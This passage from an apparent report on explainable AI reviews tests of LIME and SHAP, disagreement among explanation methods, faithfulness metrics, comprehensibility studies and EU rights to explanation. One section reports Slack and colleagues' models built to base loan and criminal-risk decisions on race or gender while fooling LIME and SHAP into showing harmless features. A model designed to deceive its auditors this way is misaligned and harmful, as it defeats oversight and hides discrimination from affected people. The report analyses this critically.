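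### Models with known reasons

Testers rarely know the real reasons for a model's outputs, so they rely on indirect measures. Alternatively, they can build a model that produces its outputs for known reasons and check whether the explainer finds those reasons.

Ribeiro and colleagues did this with reviews of books and DVDs, 2,000 of each. They trained decision trees and linear classifiers to recognise positive reviews, and limited each to at most ten features per review. LIME, which treated these classifiers as black boxes, recovered more than 90% of those features on average. A rival procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, since removing a single word often had no effect, just as clearing only the debts has no effect on the applicant's score. The result supports LIME, but these classifiers were an easy test. LIME fits simple linear models, so it should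 do well when the black box is one too, and the test doesn't show that it does as well on a large neural network.

The famous classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow was also deliberately flawed. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs, selected so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The researchers then asked 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning how they thought it worked. Twelve mentioned snow before seeing LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

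An explainer may miss a reason that someone has deliberately hidden, even if it can find reasons that nobody has tried to hide. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that based their decisions on race or gender but were designed to mislead both methods. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants, crime figures for 1,994 US communities, and data on 1,000 German loan applicants, and kept a tenth of each dataset for testing. LIME ranked a harmless feature as most important for every test case in the defendant and community data, and for 91% of those in the loan data. With the simplest models built to mislead SHAP, the sensitive feature was not ranked first in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset.

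These numbers understate how well SHAP did, because the models that misled it reproduced the openly discriminatory decisions only 75% to 91% of the time and so had lost some of the discrimination. The experiment used the standard software of 2019 and models built to deceive, so it doesn't show how often either method is wrong about an ordinary model. But an auditor can't assume that a model is ordinary, and if the lender has something to hide, a reassuring list of features from LIME or SHAP is weak evidence that the model doesn't discriminate.

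### When methods disagree

Two explanation methods often give different reasons for the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One mentioned a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the decision in one explanation and against it in another.

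Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six methods on four datasets. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the proportion of top features that two explanations share. Another, rank agreement, also requires the shared features to be in the same positions. If one method lists debts, postcode and income, and another lists postcode, debts and income, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is 1/3.

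The amount of disagreement varied widely. On news articles, where the features were words, rank agreement among the top 11 was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP shared about 95% of their top features when the features were patches of the image. But two methods that score individual pixels by how sensitive the output is to them had almost no rank correlation (0.001). Krishna and colleagues also found signs that methods disagree more about complex models, which are the ones people most need explained.

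In an online study, 25 participants, about half of them academics, compared conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Relying on intuition is worrying because it favors plausible explanations, whether or not they are accurate. If a model refuses people for a bizarre reason, those who judge by intuition will think the explanation that reveals it is the worse one.

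Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb for choosing a method, five had no way to decide, and two suggested using a metric such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary heuristics or no solution, comes from only these 14 people, so it is weak evidence.

Schmid and Wrede take inconsistent explanations as a sign of low fidelity. This seems right when variants of one method disagree, as versions of LIME do when they group pixels differently, because they are supposed to measure the same thing. Disagreement between different methods is more ambiguous. LIME reports the weights of a fitted model, whereas SHAP divides up credit for the output. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that such numbers were not directly comparable. In the invented model with overlapping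 reasons, a method that removes one feature at a time would give the applicant's debts an importance of 0, while a method that divides credit equally would give them 0.3, and neither would be mistaken. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) also observes that faithful explainers can produce different explanations because they calculate importance differently.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them, with an adjustable level of disagreement. This might reduce confusion for a data scientist, but methods that overlook the same thing can agree and all be wrong.

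### Whether the tests can be trusted

Metrics for faithfulness disagree with one another, as explanations do, although Krishna and colleagues had hoped that better metrics would settle which explanation to believe. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers have measured faithfulness in "several inequivalent ways", and the 2025 survey that describes Fake-CAM found that different metrics usually ranked saliency methods differently. Some metrics may also be biased towards particular explainers. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* warns that certain tests work so much like LIME that they may mostly measure how closely an explainer resembles it.

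One response is to test the metrics. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) measures their diagnosticity, which is how often a metric scores a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. This requires pairs of explanations in which the faithful one is already known. The paper obtains these pairs by editing models, and so applies the planted-reason test to the metrics as well as to explanations.

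Shanklin and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because testing a metric shows how reliably it measures something but not whether that is the right thing to measure. They reconstruct eight metrics in a common form and argue that they differ in the meaning they assign to an explanation, the comparisons they use to check it, and how they combine the results. A list of features could mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to cause it, and whether the list is faithful depends on which meaning is chosen. They conclude that people should choose a metric to suit the explanation's purpose rather than look for a single correct one.

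Their main example is a US creditor, which must by law give a refused applicant the "principal reasons" for its decision. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved profile, dividing the difference in their scores among the factors, and listing the factors with the largest shares.

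Shanklin and colleagues give a case in which this could mislead an applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to her risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so each gets 2, and a letter with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the enquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower her score by 4 points. If the lender's figure for her use of credit was a clerical error, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

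They don't reject the procedure, because dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite weakness. If two factors are each enough for a refusal, changing only one leaves the refusal in place, so neither gets any credit. They are more definite that the applicant should be compared with an approved profile that only just passed, because she wants to know why she fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrate their procedure with a profile well above that level.

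The manuscript has not yet been peer reviewed, and it covers only explanations that score or select features. Its argument is still persuasive, and the invented figures for debts and the phone bill support it, because no further measurement would settle which of those explanations is more faithful. But the argument doesn't justify every metric, and one that rewards Fake-CAM may simply be a bad metric.

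### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin's more basic objection is that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation agreed perfectly with what the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the black box. So every explanation of a real black box must be inaccurate somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the model in nine cases out of ten, a user who can't tell which cases those are has no grounds for trusting it.

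Ribeiro and colleagues had accepted the premise two years earlier. They wrote that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and concluded that it should be faithful near the case being explained. This suggests, in reply to Rudin, that a proxy need only be right over a stated range. Suppose the lender's model has millions of parameters but refuses everybody whose monthly repayments would exceed their income. A one-line rule describes its behaviour towards those people perfectly, even though the rule differs from the model in giving no answer about anyone else.

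The reply works only if somebody states the range, which LIME's usual output doesn't include. The range has no clear boundary, because LIME gives sampled cases gradually less weight the farther they are from the one being explained. The user sees neither how distance is measured nor how quickly the weight falls. An applicant who receives a list of feature weights can't tell whether they would still apply if she paid off half her debts. With an explicit range, a tester could at least sample cases inside it and look for exceptions. A wider range would be more useful to the applicant but would probably need a longer rule, which she might not be able to follow.

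Stating a range also doesn't rule out surrogates that use the wrong features. A rule based on race could match the arrest model for every person in some range while the model used only age and criminal history. This is also a problem for Rudin's argument. If a surrogate matched the black box on every possible input, the lender could use it instead of the black box, but the surrogate might still reach its answers differently and so fail to explain the black box.

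Rudin prefers using readable models for high-stakes decisions. She also suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, a smaller change that the lender could make immediately. If it has measured only fidelity, it can truthfully tell the applicant that its model usually rejects people with debts like hers. Before telling her that the model rejected her because of her debts, it should at least change the debts in her application and run the model again. If the answer is still no, it should try changing her debts and postcode together.

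## Can an explanation be both accurate and comprehensible?

If the lender runs those tests, it may find that either the applicant's debts or her postcode would have been enough for a refusal. The lender can then write a more accurate letter, but it will be longer because it has to explain that she would still be refused if she changed only one of them. Explaining a real model's decision might take dozens of such sentences. Guidotti and colleagues require an explanation to be both an accurate proxy and comprehensible, and it isn't obvious that one text can always be both.

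### Measuring comprehensibility

The easiest measure of comprehensibility is size, such as the number of rules or the depth of a tree, because a program can calculate it without testing people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, in which 100 people took longer over larger explanations and were less satisfied with them.

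But a word count doesn't show whether the reader knows the words, or whether a short text leaves her unsure what it means. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read news articles with notices about the use of AI. One-line notices took more attention than detailed ones, probably because readers were unsure what the short notices meant. The notices didn't explain a model, but a terse refusal letter could have the same effect.

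A better test is to ask people to predict what the model will do. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people explanations of two neural networks, one that graded wines and one that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Some participants saw the weights of a linear surrogate, some saw a decision tree, and some saw both. In forward simulation, they guessed the network's output from a case's attributes. In counterfactual simulation, they tried to change the output by altering one attribute. They found this harder because they had to reason backwards.

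The weights helped most with the wines, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms, whose attributes had less linear effects. The mushroom tree was more complex than the wine tree, so someone judging by size alone would have expected the tree to do better on wine. Participants also found the tree harder to remember than to read, which could matter to an applicant who reads her letter once and reapplies a year later.

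Researchers can score a participant's guess against the surrogate's output, which tests only whether she understood the surrogate. Scoring it against the network's output also tests the surrogate's fidelity, because a participant who follows an inaccurate surrogate perfectly will still be wrong about the network.

Researchers can also ask people whether they understood or liked an explanation. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that satisfaction depended mainly on whether people considered a counterfactual feasible, trustworthy and complete, and little on its complexity. These ratings don't show whether a person could use the explanation correctly. Self-reports can also miss effort. In the study of news notices, readers' eye movements differed between short and detailed notices, but their answers to a standard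 workload questionnaire did not.

### Adding clauses to a rule

Suppose the lender wants a single rule that describes its model to everyone it refuses. The lender starts with one condition and adds others to cover the cases the rule gets wrong. The figures below are invented.

To estimate how well a reader could predict the model from each rule, assume that she misapplies any given condition 2% of the time and that a slip reverses her answer. With k conditions, she follows the whole rule correctly with probability p = 0.98ᵏ. If the rule agrees with the model in a proportion F of cases, her own predictions agree with it in a proportion

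p × F + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

The second term covers the cases in which her slip happens to cancel out a mistake in the rule.

| Rule | Conditions | Rule agrees with model | Reader agrees with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if repayments exceed 40% of income | 1 | 78% | 77% |
| ... or if the applicant missed a payment last year | 2 | 86% | 83% |
| ... unless savings cover six months of repayments | 3 | 91% | 86% |
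| Two more conditions, about address and recent credit applications | 5 | 93% | 85% |
| Fifteen more conditions | 20 | 99% | 66% |

The rule's fidelity keeps rising as conditions are added, but the reader predicts the model best with three. With twenty, she predicts it less well than she did with one, although the rule is almost perfect. Real readers' mistakes are less regular than this, and many would not change the answer. Still, a reader's accuracy should peak like this whenever each new condition covers fewer cases than the last and the risk of confusion keeps growing.

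The best length for an explanation depends on the reader. Someone who misapplies only one condition in 200 would do best with five conditions, while a compliance officer who can run the rule as a program would do best with all twenty. This makes it hard to set a general limit on the size of an explanation.

A local explanation avoids much of the conflict, because most of the twenty conditions apply to other applicants. If the applicant's repayments are 60% of her income and she has no savings, the lender can leave out the clause about recent credit applications without making the explanation less accurate. It should keep the clause about savings, even though she has none, because savings would have got her the loan.

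### Building a readable model

Accuracy and comprehensibility don't conflict if the model is itself short enough to read, which is why Rudin recommends such models for high-stakes decisions. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation can't be inaccurate. But people still have to understand it and use it well.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. The two models were almost equally accurate. They also made the same rounded predictions for nearly every apartment in the experiment, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the models.

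In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. Those with a model guessed its prediction for each apartment, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so it was the most comprehensible by that test. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights. On average, people would have estimated prices more accurately by copying the model.

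Visible weights also made some mistakes harder to correct. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates before they saw any model, and visible weights did no harm. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed the disadvantage. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, and participants' earlier guesses may also have influenced their final estimates. The researchers had used the visible weights to work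 out which apartments the model would misprice. So transparency can help people find faults, at least if they know about models and are looking for them.

In the first two experiments, participants did worst at both predicting the model's output and estimating prices when they used the eight-feature model with visible weights. Eight weights are very few for machine learning, so a model can be readable in principle and still be too much for a person working through a series of cases. The participants were laypeople doing one kind of task, and a loan officer who used the same scorecard every day might do better.

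The first experiment also suggests that self-reports can be a poor guide to behavior. People who saw the two-feature model's weights were more confident in its predictions than people who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't rely more on the predictions. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

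### Simplifying within a stated range

If the lender keeps its complicated model, it can offer a simplification and state where it applies. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter compare such simplifications to scientific models. Newtonian physics is wrong for very small and very large things, but engineers use it successfully because they know roughly where it fails.

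Their comparison draws on the philosopher Mary Hesse, who divided a model's properties into those known to match the real thing, those known not to match, and those whose status is unknown. A surrogate for the lender's model might be right that higher debts reduce the chance of a loan, wrong about applicants with large savings, and untested on people over 70. Someone who knows all this can use the surrogate to answer her own "what if?" questions. Without that knowledge she may be misled, which Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter think is likely when a lay user receives such an approximation as an explanation of how the system works.

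Writing the limits down may not be enough. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. Everyone received a full list of the information the recommender could use, but every participant at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One participant read the list several times and still asked whether the computer considered lyrics. If people can overlook a list of inputs in a study about explanations, an applicant can easily overlook a sentence about the range of a surrogate.

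Kulesza and colleagues focused on two ways of shortening an explanation. They call an explanation sound if each part of it is true of the system, and complete if it describes all of the system. Replacing the lender's model with a simpler rule reduces soundness, and leaving out part of a true account reduces completeness. The real recommender chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed samples of those trees, and the least sound showed a single tree with only one feature.

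The researchers scored each participant's mental model, or understanding of how the system works, by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The highest score was 8.4. People who received the soundest and most complete explanation took three of the top four places, while most of those who received a moderately sound and moderately complete one scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the moderate explanation to be the best compromise.

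With four or five people per group, these scores could be partly luck. The conditions also favoured long explanations, because a researcher sat with the participants and asked about every song, and sessions lasted up to two hours. Even then, people with the soundest explanations pored over the complicated sheets about songs, and fewer of them understood how the recommender had chosen the artists. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness.

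The three lowest trust ratings came from people who received the least sound explanation, one of whom couldn't see why it kept mentioning loudness. This suggests that readers sometimes notice when an explanation is too simple. But these people weren't good at identifying what was wrong with it, because they also rated it as incomplete when it was one of the two most complete.

### Selecting a few causes

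Miller reports that people rarely give or expect the full cause of an event. They select one or two causes, and biases affect which ones they choose. Unlike a surrogate, an explanation that gives only selected causes can consist entirely of true statements.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* illustrates this with a red car. The car is red because someone painted it red, because it reflects light of certain wavelengths, and because red is its owner's favourite colour. A physics teacher and a friend of the owner would choose different reasons from these. According to the paper, a reason is a practical explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true.

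The requirement about acting is a useful test of whether a selection misleads. Suppose the lender tells the applicant about her debts but not her postcode. The letter is true, but if she spends two years paying off the debts and reapplies, the model will refuse her again. The omission misleads her because she would have acted differently had she known. Omitting a factor that could not have changed the decision, alone or in combination with others, would not harm her in this way. It might still mislead a compliance officer, who needs to know whether the model uses age even when age made no difference to this applicant.

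The lender could check its letter by asking test readers what would happen if the applicant cleared her debts. If most say she would get the loan, the letter leaves out too much.

A selection can also go wrong if the explainer chooses the causes that sound best. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who work on language processing, argued in 2020 that researchers should keep faithfulness separate from plausibility. *Beware the Rationalization Trap* cites them for the aim that explanations should describe a model's behaviour faithfully and increase users' understanding and trust. These aims can conflict. If a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's debts and postcode, a lender that wants its letter to be convincing has a motive to mention only the debts, since a postcode is not a respectable reason. Every sentence in the letter would be true, but the letter would give a false picture of the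 model.

Test readers can't detect this because they don't know what the lender left out. Someone with access to the model has to check the letter too. The lender could also reduce the temptation by committing in advance to a selection rule, such as reporting the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, even if that change involves two factors and one of them is embarrassing.

### Spreading the account over several answers

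An explanation can be given in steps. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 people read about the data behind a property recommendation tool and then wrote critiques of the tool. They saw either a summary or a detailed account, either all at once or in steps. The people who got the details in steps wrote the best critiques and reported about as much mental effort as people who read a summary. People who got the details all at once did not consistently write better critiques than people who read a summary.

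Participants felt more comfortable with summaries but didn't evaluate the tool better with them, which is another reason not to measure comprehensibility by preference alone. The result is tentative because each group had only about eight people, but it fits the suggestion by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that software should hide a model's weights until the user asks for them.

Instructions about length are a cruder way to control detail. According to *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI systems, telling a system to be concise could remove material that people new to a subject need, while telling it to be comprehensive could overload them. The study proposes adapting the response to the situation, for instance by asking which part needs clarification, but it only observed conversations, so it could not show that this works.

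Explaining in steps can fail because many people will stop after the first one. If the postcode appears only in the third step, an applicant who reads only the first is as badly misled as if the lender had never mentioned it. The first step therefore must not mislead someone who reads nothing else. In this case, adding the sentence "Paying off your debts may not be enough" to the first step would be sufficient.

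### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

European law requires an explanation to be both accurate and comprehensible. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerns a woman identified as CK. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy.

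The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. This was easy to understand, but a good score could hardly be the reason for a refusal. The Austrian court handling the dispute saw clear signs that the information was false.

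An expert appointed by that court went to the other extreme and wanted CK to have the mathematical formula, her exact value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have had to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The words "actually applied" rule out a more convenient account of some other procedure. The agency also has to explain any difference between the result it sent CK and the one that led to the refusal. But the Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain its procedure even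 if it is complicated.

The judgment doesn't specify how much detail a company may leave out to be concise. It does suggest that a national court could accept an account of the extent to which changes in the personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can be short and still correctly describe the model's behaviour. A company would still have to vary overlapping causes, such as the applicant's debts and postcode, both together and one at a time.

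Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets protected it from telling CK more. The Court replied that a company must give the information it considers secret to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk is therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This disclosure is meant to balance the two sides' interests, but it might also let someone other than the company compare the short explanation with the full procedure.

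Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a further right to an explanation. It applies to decisions that significantly affect people and are based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit scoring, even if a person makes the final decision. The explanation must be clear and meaningful and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The phrase "main elements" allows a company to select causes but doesn't specify how to choose them.

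The date from which people can rely on this right is less clear. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains these requirements, so the delay might not cover it directly. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, and a company could argue that this classification doesn't apply until December 2027.

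CK's right comes from the GDPR and doesn't depend on that date. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

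## What do people ask when they want an explanation?

CK wanted to know the logic behind her rating. Someone in her position might also wonder why a friend with a similar income got the contract, where the agency found its data, or who could review the decision. No single explanation is likely to answer all of these questions. If an explanation is an answer, its designer has to know what a question contains and which questions people ask.

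### The parts of a why-question

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, argues that a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. In his account, such a question has three parts:

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

Pₖ is the topic, the fact that the questioner takes for granted and wants explained. X is the contrast class, the set containing Pₖ and the things that could have been true instead. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. A direct answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives this answer claims that Pₖ is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A is relevant in the sense fixed by R.

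People seldom state all of this. If the applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?", the lender has to work out X and R from the context. She may be comparing the refusal with an approval, with an offer of a smaller loan, or with her neighbour's success. She may want to know about the factors in the model or about the lender's commercial reasons. "We lowered our limits in March" could be true but useless to her if she wants to know which factors in the model counted against her.

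Van Fraassen illustrates the role of context with a story about a tower. A guest complains that the tower's shadow spoils the terrace and asks why the shadow has to be so long. The host replies that he built the tower in 1930 to commemorate an ancestor's meeting with Marie Antoinette, and made it one foot high for every year since her birth. The shadow's length follows from that height and the laws of optics. A housemaid later tells the guest that the host chose the height so that the shadow would cover the terrace at every sunset, because he had first declared his love there to a woman he then murdered. The optics are the same in both accounts, but the host uses the height to explain the shadow, while the maid uses the intended shadow to explain the height.

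Questions about a model can be ambiguous in a similar way. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two senses of "why": "how come?" and "what for?". Suppose the applicant asks why the model counts her postcode against her. A developer might answer "how come?" by saying that borrowers from there had defaulted more often in the past, and that the model learned the penalty from this pattern during training. If she meant "what for?", there may be no answer, because nobody chose the penalty, though she may want to know why somebody chose to give the model postcodes.

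The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen places no adequate limit on R. If any relation can count as relevance, almost anything can explain almost anything. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) likewise describes the view that context settles both relevance and contrast as enticing but flawed. In AI decisions, a lender could declare sound lending principles relevant and answer from them even though its model had used something else. Requiring that A made a difference to the model's output whenever the question is about the model would rule this out. But that is a requirement for accuracy, and it has to come from something other than the applicant's question.

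### The same refusal with different foils

A central point in Miller's review of philosophy and psychology is that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why P happened rather than Q, even if they leave Q unsaid. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. The foil is usually what the person expected, since people tend to ask about things that surprise them.

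Miller takes three kinds of contrast from the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber. The questioner may compare two properties of one thing, two different things, or one thing at two different times. The applicant could ask all three kinds of question:

- Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?
- Why did you refuse me when you approved my neighbour?
- Why did you refuse me this year when you approved me last year?

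The following figures are invented. The lender's model adds up risk points and refuses anyone with 50 or more. The applicant moved to her current address a few months ago.

| | High debts | Listed postcode | Missed payment | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant this year | 25 | 20 | 10 | 55 | Refuse |
| Neighbour | 25 | 20 | 0 | 45 | Approve |
| Applicant last year | 25 | 0 | 10 | 35 | Approve |

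If the foil is an approval, the answer involves all three factors, because removing any one of them would have brought her below 50. If the foil is the neighbour's approval, the answer is the missed payment, since the neighbour has the same debts and postcode. If the foil is last year's approval, the answer is that she moved house. A list of factors ranked by points would put her debts at the top each time, although they don't explain why her result differs from the neighbour's or from last year's.

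Lipton argues that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer than requests for a complete explanation, because the explainer needs only the difference between the two cases. The figures support this, since one factor answers the question about the neighbour. Miller adds that many AI systems that accept contrastive questions lose this advantage because they explain the fact and the foil separately. The applicant would then have two full lists to compare. The short answer also creates a privacy problem for the lender, because it reveals that the applicant's neighbour has not missed a payment. The lender could avoid this by describing an invented applicant instead.

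People often leave the foil unstated, which is a harder problem. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but not for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too. If software assumed that the foil was simply "not P", it would have to give all the causes of P, as Lipton shows. Miller suggests inferring the foil from whatever is abnormal about the case, or from the person's gestures and gaze. Asking the person seems more reliable where it is possible, and the foil they give also points to the part of the system they don't understand.

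Van Bouwel and Weber think that some why-questions have no foil. In their view, people also ask about plain facts, typically out of curiosity, and a good answer then traces an unbroken chain of causes. The compliance officer who wants to know everything that went into a refusal is probably asking for something like this. Miller's claim that people request only contrastive explanations therefore seems too strong, though it fits the applicant well.

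### What, how and why

Miller proposes classifying explanatory questions by the reasoning an explainer needs to answer them. He bases the classification on the "ladder of causation" devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. The examples in the last column are this report's own.

| Question | Reasoning | What the explainer has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What? | Associative | Infer from observed events which unobserved ones could have occurred | What in my file could have produced this score? |
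| How? | Interventionist | Simulate a change and see whether the event still happens | Would you still refuse me if I cleared my debts? |
| Why? | Counterfactual | Simulate alternative causes and see whether the event still happens | Why did you refuse me rather than approve me? |

This scheme groups "what if" questions with how-questions. Why-questions are the most demanding because the explainer has to imagine other events in place of those that happened, and may also need the other two kinds of reasoning.

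For a loan model, the gap between how and why is smaller than it looks in the table, because in both cases a program can change an entry in the application and run the model again. The difficulty returns when the applicant asks about more than the model. If she had never missed the payment, she might not have borrowed money to catch up, and her debts would be lower today. In that case, running the model with only the missed payment deleted would correctly describe the model but give the wrong answer about what would have happened to her.

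### Question lists before machine learning

Designers of AI systems were listing the questions users might ask long before anyone wrote about "XAI". MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. When it requested a fact about the patient, the doctor could enter the command WHY, meaning "why do you want to know?", and MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Repeating the command moved up the chain of reasoning to the goal that the rule served. The command HOW listed the rules MYCIN had used to reach a conclusion.

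These answers were accurate because MYCIN did reason with those rules, but they were less useful for understanding why a rule was sensible. William Clancey, who built a teaching program on top of MYCIN, pointed out in 1983 that one of its rules was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth, but the rule didn't include this, so a student who asked for the justification would have got only the rule.

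MYCIN's designers had decided which questions to support, whereas Brian Lim and Anind Dey gathered questions from users. They showed people scenarios involving context-aware applications, which are programs that respond to a person's surroundings or activity, and collected the questions people asked. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) summarises the types of question they found. Some concerned the program's inputs and outputs, and others concerned its logic (why, how, why not, what else and what if). People also wanted to know how certain the program was and how they could control it. Tim Miller notes that "why not?" questions were common in these studies, which supports his view that people ask with a foil in mind.

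### The question bank

Liao and her co-authors wanted a similar list for machine learning. Instead of first asking users, they took existing explanation methods, starting from the classification by Guidotti and colleagues, and worked out which questions each method could answer. They kept Lim and Dey's how, why, why not and what if, and added two questions based on the methods. "How to be that?" asks what would change the output, and "how to still be this?" asks what could change without affecting it. They also included three categories of descriptive information, on the system's input (its training data), output and performance, for a total of nine.

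Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different AI products. The interviewees listed the questions that users of their product would ask, then saw cards with the researchers' categories and discussed whether each applied. This order reduced the risk that the cards would suggest questions to them, although the researchers also counted questions that came up later in the conversation.

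The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted one of the nine categories. The researchers set aside 22 others as specific to one product, such as a request for the summary of an article. That left 148 questions, of which 24, or about one in six, fitted none of the categories. Some of these were about how the system changes over time and how users can change it. Others were about what a term meant, why the system used a certain piece of data, or what had happened to other people who used it. Requests to define a term or justify a factor often arise only after someone has received an explanation, so they were likely to be missing from a list based on what explanation software produces. The researchers added these questions to the bank, along with questions that belonged to the original categories but were not covered by their examples, such as how large the training sample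 was.

Designers ranked questions about individual decisions near the top, and such questions came up for every product. They ranked questions about performance near the bottom, which surprised the researchers. This low ranking may reflect designers' concerns as much as users' interests, because many designers were reluctant to display accuracy figures that laypeople might misread or find off-putting. Only three questions fell into the "what if" and "how to be" categories, but few commercial products offered such explanations, so users may not have known that they could ask for them.

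All of the evidence is second-hand, since designers were reporting what users ask, and it comes from one company. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from users themselves. It includes interviews with people at a manufacturing company who were going to use an automated planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions to achieve a set of goals. They asked why a task was impossible, why the plan left out a goal, what would happen if they insisted on that goal, and how they could achieve it. These questions resemble the bank's "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to be that", even though a planner is very different from a trained classifier.

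### Matching questions to methods

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turns the bank into a guide for product teams, who collect users' questions and then look up methods that could answer them. The table below lists the guide's main suggestions. Some problems in the last column come from the interviews with designers, and others follow from how the methods work.

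| Question | As a loan applicant might ask it | Suggested answer | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model decide in general? | Overall feature importances, rules or a surrogate tree | The surrogate may be wrong about her case |
| Why | Why did it refuse me? | Feature importances from LIME or SHAP, a rule her case fits, or similar cases | The answer may not address her foil |
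| Why not | Why didn't it approve me? | Changes that would have led to approval, or typical approved cases | The software may not know which alternative she expected |
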